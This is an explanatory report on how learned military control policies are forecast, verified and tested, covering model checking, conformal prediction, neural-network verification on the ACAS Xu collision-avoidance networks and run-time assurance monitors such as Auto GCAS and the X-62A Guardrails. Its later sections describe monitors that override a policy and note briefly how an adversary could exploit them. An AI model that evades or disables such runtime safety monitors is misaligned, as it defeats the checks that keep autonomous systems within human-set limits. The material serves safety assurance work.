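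Software called a model checker can calculate such a probability from a list of situations and the chances of moving between them. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* describes how this was done in 2026 with a checker called Storm. A program finds the policy's action in the first situation, adds the situations that could follow, and repeats this for each new one, so the list leaves out situations that the policy cannot reach. The same checker can find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. This helps a planner because a 20% chance of heavy losses calls for a better policy if the minimum is 5%, but for a different mission if the minimum is 19%.

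*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The method requires the future to depend only on the current situation and action, so if a crew's fatigue affects its shooting, the description of the situation must include fatigue. For battles with too many situations to list, analysts can check the statements by sampling, as *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does for small test problems.

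### How far off can the rollouts be?

A probability estimated from N independent rollouts has a standard error, or typical size of error, of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true probability. For p = 5% and 100 rollouts this is about 2.2 percentage points, so the estimate could easily come out at 2% or 8%. With 10,000 rollouts it is about 0.2 points. Halving the error always takes four times as many rollouts.

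Rare disasters are the hardest outcomes to estimate. If a plan has a 10% chance of disaster, a staff that runs 20 rollouts has a 12% chance of never seeing one, and would then conclude that the plan causes no losses. If no disaster occurs in 25 rollouts, the true probability of one could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 5% takes at least 59 rollouts without a disaster.

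*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports the same effect for robot arms. Simulated tests that reused the few starting positions of the real trials gave wide error ranges, and using 200 random starting positions narrowed them considerably. However, these formulas account only for random variation within the simulator. If the simulator makes every missile too accurate, a million rollouts will give a precise but wrong estimate, and only real trials, which a later section covers, can reveal the error.

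### Forecasting losses without decisions

Armed forces had equations for predicting losses long before they could simulate thousands of battles. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester proposed describing a battle by how fast each side's strength falls. For aimed fire, the equations are

dx/dt = −a·y

dy/dt = −b·x

where x and y are the strengths of Blue and Red, a is the rate at which one Red unit destroys Blue units, and b is the reverse. If a and b are equal, x² − y² stays constant throughout the battle. Ten Blue units fighting six Red ones to the end therefore have √(100 − 36) = 8 left. This is Lanchester's square law, and it explains why concentrating forces pays.

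If the battle is instead a series of one-to-one duels, x − y stays constant and Blue has only 4 units left. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) fits a more general version to the Battle of Kursk and associates this linear law with "ancient conditions".

Which of Lanchester's two laws applies depends on how many units can fire at once, which the policy partly determines. Masek and colleagues' evolved trees won at the choke point by blocking the gap with a heavy unit, which limited how many enemies could reach the artillery behind it. Lanchester's equations could describe the resulting losses, given the right law and rates, but nobody could have derived the tactic of blocking the gap from them.

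Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation*, tested how well such equations match a detailed simulator. They simulated a tank battle in open desert 500 times and estimated the loss rates from the recorded casualties. The equations also included a term for how often each side could see a target. The defenders' average losses were 3.13 in the simulation and 3.09 from the equations, and the attackers' were 8.06 and 7.23.

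Das and colleagues concluded that the differences were not significant, but they used a strict 1% threshold. On their one-sided test, a gap as large as the one for the attackers would arise by chance 1.3% of the time, so it would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold. The equations also did not reproduce the end of the battle, since their curves kept falling after the simulated sides had stopped fighting at a set balance of forces.

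Lanchester's equations have only a few inputs and take a fraction of a second to solve, so a planner can quickly see how much an extra company might matter, provided the rates stay the same. Das and colleagues give a version that accounts for chance by assigning a probability to every combination of surviving strengths. The basic equations ignore where units are. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* (Lauren, 2005), a New Zealand defence report, proposes a replacement that takes account of how forces spread out.

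Rollouts are slower than Lanchester equations, but they can show the effects of particular decisions, such as sending tanks round the flank, and which units are lost and where. An analyst can summarise a policy compactly by fitting Lanchester rates to its rollouts, but a retrained policy may fight differently and need new rates. The equations can also serve as a check on the rollouts. If the equations predict heavy losses and the rollouts show almost none, the analyst should find out whether the policy is using a good tactic or exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

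### Grading outcomes against a standard

Most users will not want to study histograms before every mission. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) propose that an autonomous system report its machine self-confidence, a calculated grade of how well it can do a task. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), has five factors: the likely outcomes, the method used to choose actions, the system's model of the world, alignment, and past experience. They give detailed methods for calculating the first two.

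The original outcome grade compared total reward with a threshold, so a user had to know what the reward meant. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, replaced it with generalised outcome assessment (GOA). The user chooses an outcome that matters, such as targets visited, and a minimum standard for it, z\*. The system then simulates its plan many times. If z is the level reached and P(z) is the share of rollouts that reach it, the grade is

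U = sum of (z − z\* + 1) · P(z) over all z at or above z\*

L = sum of (z\* − z) · P(z) over all z below z\*

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L)

U measures how far the outcomes exceed the standard, and L measures how far they fall short of it. GOA runs from −1, when every rollout falls short, to 1, when every rollout meets the standard. The software labels the score "very good" above 0.5, "good" from 0.2 to 0.5, "fair" around zero and "very bad" below −0.5.

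If the standard is that at least nine of ten units survive, the steady plan, which always leaves nine, has U = 1 and L = 0, so its grade is 1. The gamble has U = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and L = 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so its grade is 0.9/2.7, or 0.33. GOA therefore separates two plans that have the same average, but the operator would still see the gamble rated "good" despite its 10% chance of losing the whole force.

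The grade also depends on how the designers group the outcomes. If they use only two groups, "nine or ten survive" and "fewer than nine survive", the gamble has U = 0.9 and L = 0.1 and scores 0.8, or "very good". The rollouts have not changed, but losing all ten units now counts the same as losing two. A user should see the grade next to the probability of meeting the standard and the worst outcomes in the rollouts.

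Conlon and colleagues tested GOA on a simulated fixed-wing drone that had one minute to fly near as many of six targets as possible. The drone chose its actions by planning with a neural network that predicts how the aircraft will move, which they had trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random controls. They ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 metres per second:

| Outcome | Calm air, average (spread) | Wind, average (spread) |
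|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The spread is the standard deviation. When the standard was at least 40% battery left, the grade was "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. When it was reaching at least three targets, the grade was "very good" in calm air and about even in wind, where some rollouts reached four targets and others none. When it was reaching the first target within 20 seconds, the grade was "very good" in both conditions, although in some windy rollouts the drone did not reach that target until the last few seconds of the minute.

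The grade responded sensibly to the weather, but the experiment did not test its accuracy against a separate set of flights, simulated or real. Even a perfect grade from 25 rollouts is compatible with failure in about one mission in nine.

There is some evidence that such grades help people. Conlon and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which reports of machine self-confidence made supervisors better at deciding whether to accept or reject delivery tasks for simulated vehicles.

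### Machines that know their limits

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, partly funded the drone study. DARPA (2019) had announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance. One reason was that machine-learning systems at the time could not warn their human partners when weather or lighting made them less reliable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations. The programme is now complete, but DARPA's *CAML* page lists only its aims, so the public evidence of its results comes from participants' papers.

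*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), from the defence company BAE Systems, describes a network that estimates the distance to obstacles. The company trained it on half of a set of 80,000 simulated images, which included rain, snow, dusk and night. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance and predicted how well it would do in given conditions. An operator could then learn before a mission that the network is unreliable in snow.

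Dietterich and Hostetler presented another result, the prediction interval, as CAML work and tested it on battles in StarCraft II. These papers show that a system can forecast its own performance in simulated conditions like those it trained in. None of them reports a field test in which a unit relied on such a forecast.

### When 80% should mean 80%

A forecast is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, contrast calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. A model that predicts a 55% chance of success for every mission that will fail and 60% for every mission that will succeed discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. If it instead predicted the overall success rate for every mission, it would be calibrated but useless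 for choosing among them.

To measure calibration, analysts sort forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |average forecast − actual success rate|

Suppose 60 of 100 missions had a forecast 90% chance of success, and 45 of them succeeded. The other 40 had a forecast 30% chance, and 12 succeeded. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.30| = 0.09. All of it comes from the overoptimistic 90% forecasts, which are the most likely to persuade a commander to go ahead.

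Cao and colleagues' robots forecast their success by checking whether the assumptions behind their software still held, for example that the camera worked. A second model then estimated whether that forecast was correct, partly from how similar the situation was to past experience. In a simulated maze and in laboratory tests with a real robot arm, the second model was as well calibrated as standard corrections and discriminated very well even where the original forecast did not.

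Conformal prediction corrects forecasts using a set of rollouts not used in training. Suppose an analyst runs 99 battles, sorts them by vehicles lost, and finds that the 90th-lowest loss is four. If a further battle comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that four or fewer vehicles will be lost. This works for any policy and any distribution of losses.

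Dietterich and Hostetler apply the idea to a whole battle. The simplest version of their method finds the largest deviation from the average in each rollout, measured in standard deviations, and ranks the rollouts by it to produce a band that should contain an entire new battle with the chosen probability. A separate 90% interval for each of 50 steps would not be enough, because the chance that all 50 hold at once could be as low as 0.5% if the errors were independent. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes the same point about checking whether a controller stays safe.

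The guarantee holds on average over starting situations. If one attack in ten takes place at night, a 90% band could be wrong for every night attack and still meet the guarantee overall. Coverage also varies with the rollouts used, and Dietterich and Hostetler offer a stricter guarantee for safety-critical uses.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction to tasks with no fixed end. The method adds the rewards from the first few steps to an estimate of the rest, drawn from a learned distribution, and corrects the result with held-out data. In two small simulated problems, intervals taken straight from the learned distribution covered the true outcome less often than the intended 90%, while the corrected intervals came close. The corrected intervals also held up when the data came from a slightly different policy. However, they describe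 discounted reward, so a commander would still need to work out what a range of −3 to 5 points means in vehicles.

### Errors that grow

Conformal guarantees assume that the rollouts and the real mission come from the same conditions. This assumption can fail if the rollouts run in a learned world model, a network trained to predict the next situation from the current one. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can build up.

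*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the growth. If each step adds an error of up to ε and multiplies existing errors by up to L, the total after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 metre and L = 1.1, this comes to 16 metres after 10 steps and more than a kilometre after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 metres. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the situation amplifies differences. They tend to shrink when a vehicle is following a road, but grow in a firefight where one missed shot decides who survives.

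*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, in simulated robot tasks, one type of world model predicted the early steps about as well as the alternatives, but by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples. A different training method reduced the corruption. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies reduce such errors but none eliminates them. Short rollouts are safer but leave out later consequences, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a reliable short forecast does not establish that a policy is safe over a longer period.

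Some recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for six robot policies correlated closely with their real ones (a correlation of 0.983, with 90 real sessions per policy). Errors in individual predictions may partly cancel out when they are averaged into a success rate. However, the world model received the actions that the policy took in each session. A forecast made before a mission would have to predict those actions too, since they depend on what the policy will see.

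### An enemy who does something else

Simulated forecasts of combat always include an assumption about the enemy. Suppose the chance of losing more than two vehicles is 5% if Red attacks head-on, as the simulator assumes, and 40% if it waits in ambush. If there is a one-in-five chance of an ambush, the true risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Running more rollouts against the head-on attack would estimate the 5% more precisely but would not move the forecast closer to 12%.

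The enemy may also change its behaviour in response to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) studies a milder case, in which pedestrians react to a self-driving car. Changing the car's policy changes how the pedestrians behave, so a conformal guarantee based on their old behaviour may fail. The paper proposes updating the policy in small rounds and widening the safety margin to allow for how much their behaviour might change. This relies on a limit to how strongly they react, and an enemy trying to defeat the policy may look for a reaction that the margin does not cover.

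Giving a commander a separate forecast for each plausible enemy plan, such as "5% if they attack, 40% if they wait", would therefore be more honest than giving a single figure. Staff can then argue about how likely an ambush is, which they probably know more about than the simulator's designers. These forecasts will still leave out plans nobody thought of.

### Updating the forecast during the mission

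Even a good forecast goes out of date once the mission begins. In the example with independent losses, suppose three of the ten units are lost in the first ten steps, when the forecast was about two. If the chance of loss is still 2% per step, about 4.2 of the seven remaining units will survive to step 35 on average. But three losses in roughly 85 unit-steps suggest a rate nearer 3.5%, which would leave only about 2.9. The evidence is weak, since three or more losses would happen by chance in 27% of battles at the original rate, so a sensible update would fall between the two figures.

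*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) shows how to automate such updates. The user gives a target range for the final result, and at each step the system estimates the probability of ending within it. Under what the paper calls an "autonomy contract", the system alerts the user if this probability drops below a set level. In StarCraft II, the paper's main military-style example, the user might then send reinforcements in time to affect the result. The estimates were well calibrated in StarCraft II and in a simulated conservation problem.

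A fault in the vehicle may require a new plan as well as a new forecast. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026), the system estimates which part has weakened and by how much, adjusts its policy, and predicts the result with several world models. The forecast's uncertainty combines disagreement among the models with uncertainty about the fault. The system uses the adjusted policy only if the lower end of the forecast meets the required standard, which is stricter than requiring only the average to meet it.

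Slow forecasting is a problem for aircraft. Conlon and colleagues needed about 47 seconds to run 25 rollouts of a one-minute mission, and a fixed-wing drone, unlike a ground robot, cannot stop while it recalculates. Reusing earlier rollouts saves time, but they may be worthless if the weather changes or an unexpected enemy appears, which is when the operator most needs a new forecast.

An early warning may be enough in such cases. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah et al., 2026) adds a warning system to an existing policy. The user chooses how far in advance warnings should come and sets a limit on the rate of missed failures, and Katz and colleagues prove that the system stays below that limit. A system that warned constantly would also meet the limit, so the rate of false alarms matters just as much. Their false alarm rate was close to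 the lowest possible in small problems where the minimum can be calculated, but that minimum cannot be calculated for anything as complicated as a battle.

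## What can be proved about a policy, and what can be enforced while it runs?

An air force may find a 1% chance of a mid-air collision unacceptable, even if the forecast is accurate. For outcomes like this, people want a guarantee. Engineers can try to prove before a mission that the policy will never cause the outcome, or they can add a separate mechanism that overrides the policy when it is about to cause it.

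### Checking every input at once

A test shows what a network does in one situation. Distances, speeds and angles can take infinitely many values, so tests cannot cover them all. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a property holds over a whole region of inputs, or to find a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

A made-up network with two neurons shows how this works. Its input x is the distance to a target in kilometres, and its output y is a score for firing:

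a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weapon fires when y is above 1.5. Friendly infantry may be anywhere within 2 km, so the weapon should never fire at a target that close. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 for every x from 0 to 2.

The quickest check uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Here a lies between 0 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is 2 − 0 = 2. That is above 1.5, so the check is inconclusive. But y never reaches 2, because a is 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. The bound is too high because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although both receive the same x.

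An exact check treats each combination of neurons being on (positive) or off (zero) as a separate case. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. When x is between 1 and 2, both are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The score therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property. If the weapon fired at any score above 0.9, the same calculation would produce a counterexample, such as x = 1.

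The difficulty is the number of cases. Two neurons have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. In practice, a program can skip most combinations. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons into on and off cases before tighter bounds settled the rest.

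### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a civil system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. The original ACAS Xu policy was a table of scores, computed to reduce collisions without raising too many unnecessary alerts. The table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers with little memory, so researchers trained 45 networks, together under 3 MB, to imitate it. Each network has 300 neurons. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

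Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the tested points. Reluplex checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 |
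| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the aircraft are far apart in altitude, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
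| If they are far apart in altitude and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network tested |

The last violation took about 11 hours to find and was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. The team planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of the second property mattered less. These networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the team judged that acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. A proof only establishes the property as written, and the property itself can be wrong.

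A proof can also take much longer when it covers a larger region. Reluplex took 6 seconds to show that changes of up to 0.01 to one particular input would not alter the advice, but about four hours for changes ten times larger.

Tools have since become much better. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams in the field's annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools. Three of the thirteen settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. At least 35 of those 47 concern the property that the 2017 team had decided not to worry about. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of the problems in about two seconds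 each. Reluplex had averaged more than two hours per network on the first property in the table.

The leading tools run on graphics processors and compute tighter bounds by passing formulas in x, rather than plain numbers, from layer to layer, so that the x terms in an expression such as x − (x − 1) can cancel. They split neurons into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 on a set of much smaller classifiers. The organisers had chosen hard cases for the second set, including 18 that the tool had earlier failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

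The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times. Even the winner did so once, on problems designed to hide counterexamples. Computers also round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check. Because a false proof is more dangerous than no proof, a military authority should probably ask for that too.

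### From one decision to a whole encounter

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls properties like those in the table "only sanity checks". Each piece of advice can be sensible while the sequence leads to a collision. For example, if an intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following the previous advice and climbs. The aircraft passes above the intruder, so the network now advises a climb, but the pilot, still a few seconds behind, descends towards the intruder.

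A proof that rules this out has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy, aircraft, pilot and intruder together. Julian and Kochenderfer use reachability analysis, which works out every situation that could follow from a given start. They built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the real ones. One, VerticalCAS, advises climbing or descending.

The analysis divides the possible situations into 653,600 cells, each covering a small range of altitude differences, climb rates and times until the aircraft meet. A verification tool finds all the advice the networks could give anywhere in each cell. For each piece of advice, the analysis calculates where the aircraft could be one second later, given assumed limits on acceleration, and marks every cell that overlaps this area. It then repeats the calculation from the marked cells. If the set of marked cells stops changing and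 contains no near collision (less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally), no sequence of advice can lead to one.

VerticalCAS passed, and the proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6. A failure of this kind does not show that the system is dangerous, because the method may include near collisions that could never happen. It marks a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only a corner of it.

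With a three-second pilot delay, the analysis found many possible near collisions, caused by the repeated reversals described above. Adding a rule outside the network to block a second reversal removed them. For the second system, HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, a 5% error in the intruder's measured position was enough to prevent a proof.

The assumptions about the intruder matter most for military use. In VerticalCAS the intruder flies level. In the basic proof for HorizontalCAS it flies straight at 185 feet per second, while the protected aircraft flies at 200. When the two speeds were equal, the method could not prove safety. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that the method generally cannot prove safety against an intruder with as much control as the protected aircraft, because the intruder could chase it. Unlike a civil aircraft, an enemy interceptor has a reason to do so.

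The computation this method requires also grows quickly with the number of inputs. HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion calls to the verification tool, although each of its networks has only three inputs. A unit in the TigerClaw battles observed 17 quantities, and dividing each into ten ranges would give 10¹⁷ cells.

The verification competition now includes some closed-loop problems. Their designers build the vehicle's motion into the network so that ordinary tools can check the whole loop. In 2026 two tools settled all 80 problems about the stability of a small simulated drone. These problems modelled the drone's motion with a second network trained to approximate it, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

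### When the outcome is a matter of chance

Reachability analysis checks whether a bad outcome is possible. In combat it nearly always is, so its probability is more useful. Model checkers such as Storm calculate that probability by solving equations.

Suppose a drone crosses a defended valley under a fixed policy. While the drone is hidden, each step gives it a 70% chance of getting through, a 20% chance of remaining hidden in the valley and a 10% chance of being detected. Once detected, it evades, with a 60% chance of hiding again and a 40% chance of destruction. Let h be the probability that a hidden drone is eventually destroyed, and d the same probability for a detected one. Then

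h = 0.2h + 0.1d

d = 0.6h + 0.4

The solution is h = 0.054 and d = 0.43, so a drone that enters unseen has a 5.4% chance of being destroyed. This result has no sampling error, however rare the outcome.

The checker only needs to run the network once in each listed situation, so the size of the network hardly matters, unlike in ReLU verification. The number of situations does matter a great deal, since ten units with 100 possible positions and ten damage levels each have 10³⁰ joint situations.

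As with rollouts, the answer depends on the assumptions about the enemy. If the chance of detection per step is really 20% and the chance of remaining hidden is 10%, the risk nearly doubles to 10.3%.

### Run-time assurance

The rule against a second reversal in VerticalCAS worked without any change to the network. Run-time assurance applies the same idea to safety limits in general. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a US Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, opens with an F-16 incident from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

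Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and here it was supervising a human. But a monitor of this kind does not depend on who or what is flying, so it can supervise a learned policy in the same way:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be a moment later if it carries out the command.
3. From that point, the monitor checks whether a simple, trusted backup manoeuvre could still keep the vehicle within its limits.
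4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The policy regains control when its commands pass the check again.

If the backup works at the start, and the monitor allows only commands after which the backup will still work, then the backup is always available. This holds for any policy, so developers can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof. They need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the policy.

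The switching condition has to be stricter than the limit itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every situation that does not break a limit now, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the vehicle can stay within its limits.

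Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 20 m/s, its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m and the vehicle covers 2 m between checks, so the monitor must brake when less than 42 m remain. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s every second, stopping takes 50 m, and a vehicle that brakes at the same threshold hits the wall at 8 to 9 m/s. Designing for the wet road would raise the threshold to 52 m, so the monitor would override the policy 10 m earlier on dry roads too.

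This trade-off between safety and freedom of action appears in real systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, to interfere less with the mission. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, expect recovery controllers to be safe but very likely disruptive, and use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to them. That may reduce needless interventions, but it makes the monitor a learned policy too, which needs its own verification.

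A monitor can also blend commands instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, which the system calculates by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current position, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero.

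Guardrails flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in five test flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system completed all 14 test points. The altitude and position limits held. In one test the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into forbidden airspace while Guardrails had almost complete control. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the software's simplified model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The system also started to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor.

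These tests are good evidence that a monitor can enforce simple limits on a real fighter even when the pilot tries to break them. The tests had no opponent, so they measured interventions but not how much an interruption would hurt performance in a fight. They also did not include a learned policy, although Guardrails could supervise one.

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to inspect a spacecraft and enforced limits on position and speed while the networks ran. The physical tests used drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft, so they show that the combination works on real hardware but don't show whether it works in orbit.

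*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* presents run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should not replace confidence in the policy. If the monitor constantly overrides a poor policy, the system may never crash, but it will not complete its mission.

### Limits that nobody can write as a formula

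Hobbs and colleagues write the rule that a wingman must stay at least 30 m from its leader as

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

where the x and y values are the positions of the two aircraft at the same altitude. The aircraft can measure every quantity in this formula. "Do not attack civilians" has no equivalent, because no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. That depends on who people are and what they are doing, and sometimes on why.

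Engineers usually replace a requirement like this with something measurable. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which the requirement that a service must not return a diagnosis from an unsuitable image becomes a rule to reject images whose blur score is above 0.35. For a weapon, the rule might be not to fire if an image classifier gives more than a 1% probability that a civilian is present. A verification tool could prove that the policy follows this rule for every possible classifier output. But the rule would have the same gap as an action mask, since it would still allow a shot at civilians whom the classifier failed to recognise.

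Other substitutes do not require recognition. A geofence can prevent a weapon from firing into an area around a hospital, and a monitor can enforce it as reliably as the system can determine the weapon's position and where the shot will land. This protects civilians inside the fence but not those outside it.

A monitor that relies on recognition will block some shots it should allow and allow some it should block. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 shots, 20 of them at civilians, and the monitor blocks 95% of the shots at civilians and 5% of the others. It stops 19 shots at civilians and lets one through, but it also stops 49 shots at legitimate targets. Most of its interventions would therefore be mistakes, and crews who notice this may want to switch it off.

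Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup action. In the X-62A tests it was a level 180-degree turn, which works well for avoiding forbidden airspace but could be fatal if a missile is approaching. Against an enemy with a faster aircraft or a better missile, there may be no manoeuvre that guarantees survival, in which case the safe set is empty and the monitor has nothing to enforce. For a weapon, holding fire is nearly always available as a backup. It protects an airliner that a ship's radar has mistaken for a missile, but it doesn't protect the ship's crew if the contact really is a missile.

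An enemy who learns how a monitor behaves may also exploit it. A cheap drone flown repeatedly at an aircraft could trigger the aircraft's collision avoidance and push it away from its target.

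## How are these policies tested, and what does a passed test show?

Proofs and monitors work for limits that someone can write as a formula. To learn whether a policy can find its target in rain, or helps its crew, people have to test it. Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. Testers usually begin in a simulator, where they can do thousands of runs, and move towards real equipment, where they can do only a few.

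### From the simulator to the field

The interceptor drone in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) went from simulation to real flight. Its neural network uses filtered data from one camera, along with the aircraft's own motion, to set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second. The intended targets include long-range strike drones such as the Shahed.

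The team flew the real aircraft three times to estimate how it responds to the air and its controls, and built a simulator from the results. They then made the simulated camera unreliable. The chance that it detects a target d metres away in any one frame is

0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−d/150)

The detection rate is 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 and 18% at 300. Missed detections come in clusters, and each detection arrives late. The software combines the late detection with the aircraft's current attitude, so the target seems to move when the aircraft turns. If the aircraft rotates at 60 degrees a second and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the error is 6 degrees, or about 10 metres at a distance of 100. In the simulator, an interception succeeds if the aircraft passes within 3 metres of the target.

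Simulated runs can reveal a bad tactic, or a policy that works only when detections arrive quickly, but not problems that depend on something the simulator leaves out. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their policy to avoid stalls, in which the wings lose lift, and did not model how the aircraft flies after one. Their simulated runs, however many are run, therefore can't show whether the policy could recover from a stall.

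In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real onboard computer runs the policy while a simulator supplies the surroundings. This exposes faults in timing and in the connections between components, but the air is still simulated. A policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each one, and a network that easily meets this limit on a workstation may miss it on a small computer that is also processing video. The interceptor's detector runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with an added chip for neural networks.

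Flight tests expose a policy to real air, light and vibration. The interceptor succeeded against manoeuvring fixed-wing targets, which is good evidence that the policy still works outside the simulator. But the target had the same small airframe as the interceptor, while Shahed-type drones can exceed 250 km/h. The team compared the policy with conventional guidance methods only in simulation, where the policy did better under most conditions, so the flights don't show that it is better in the air.

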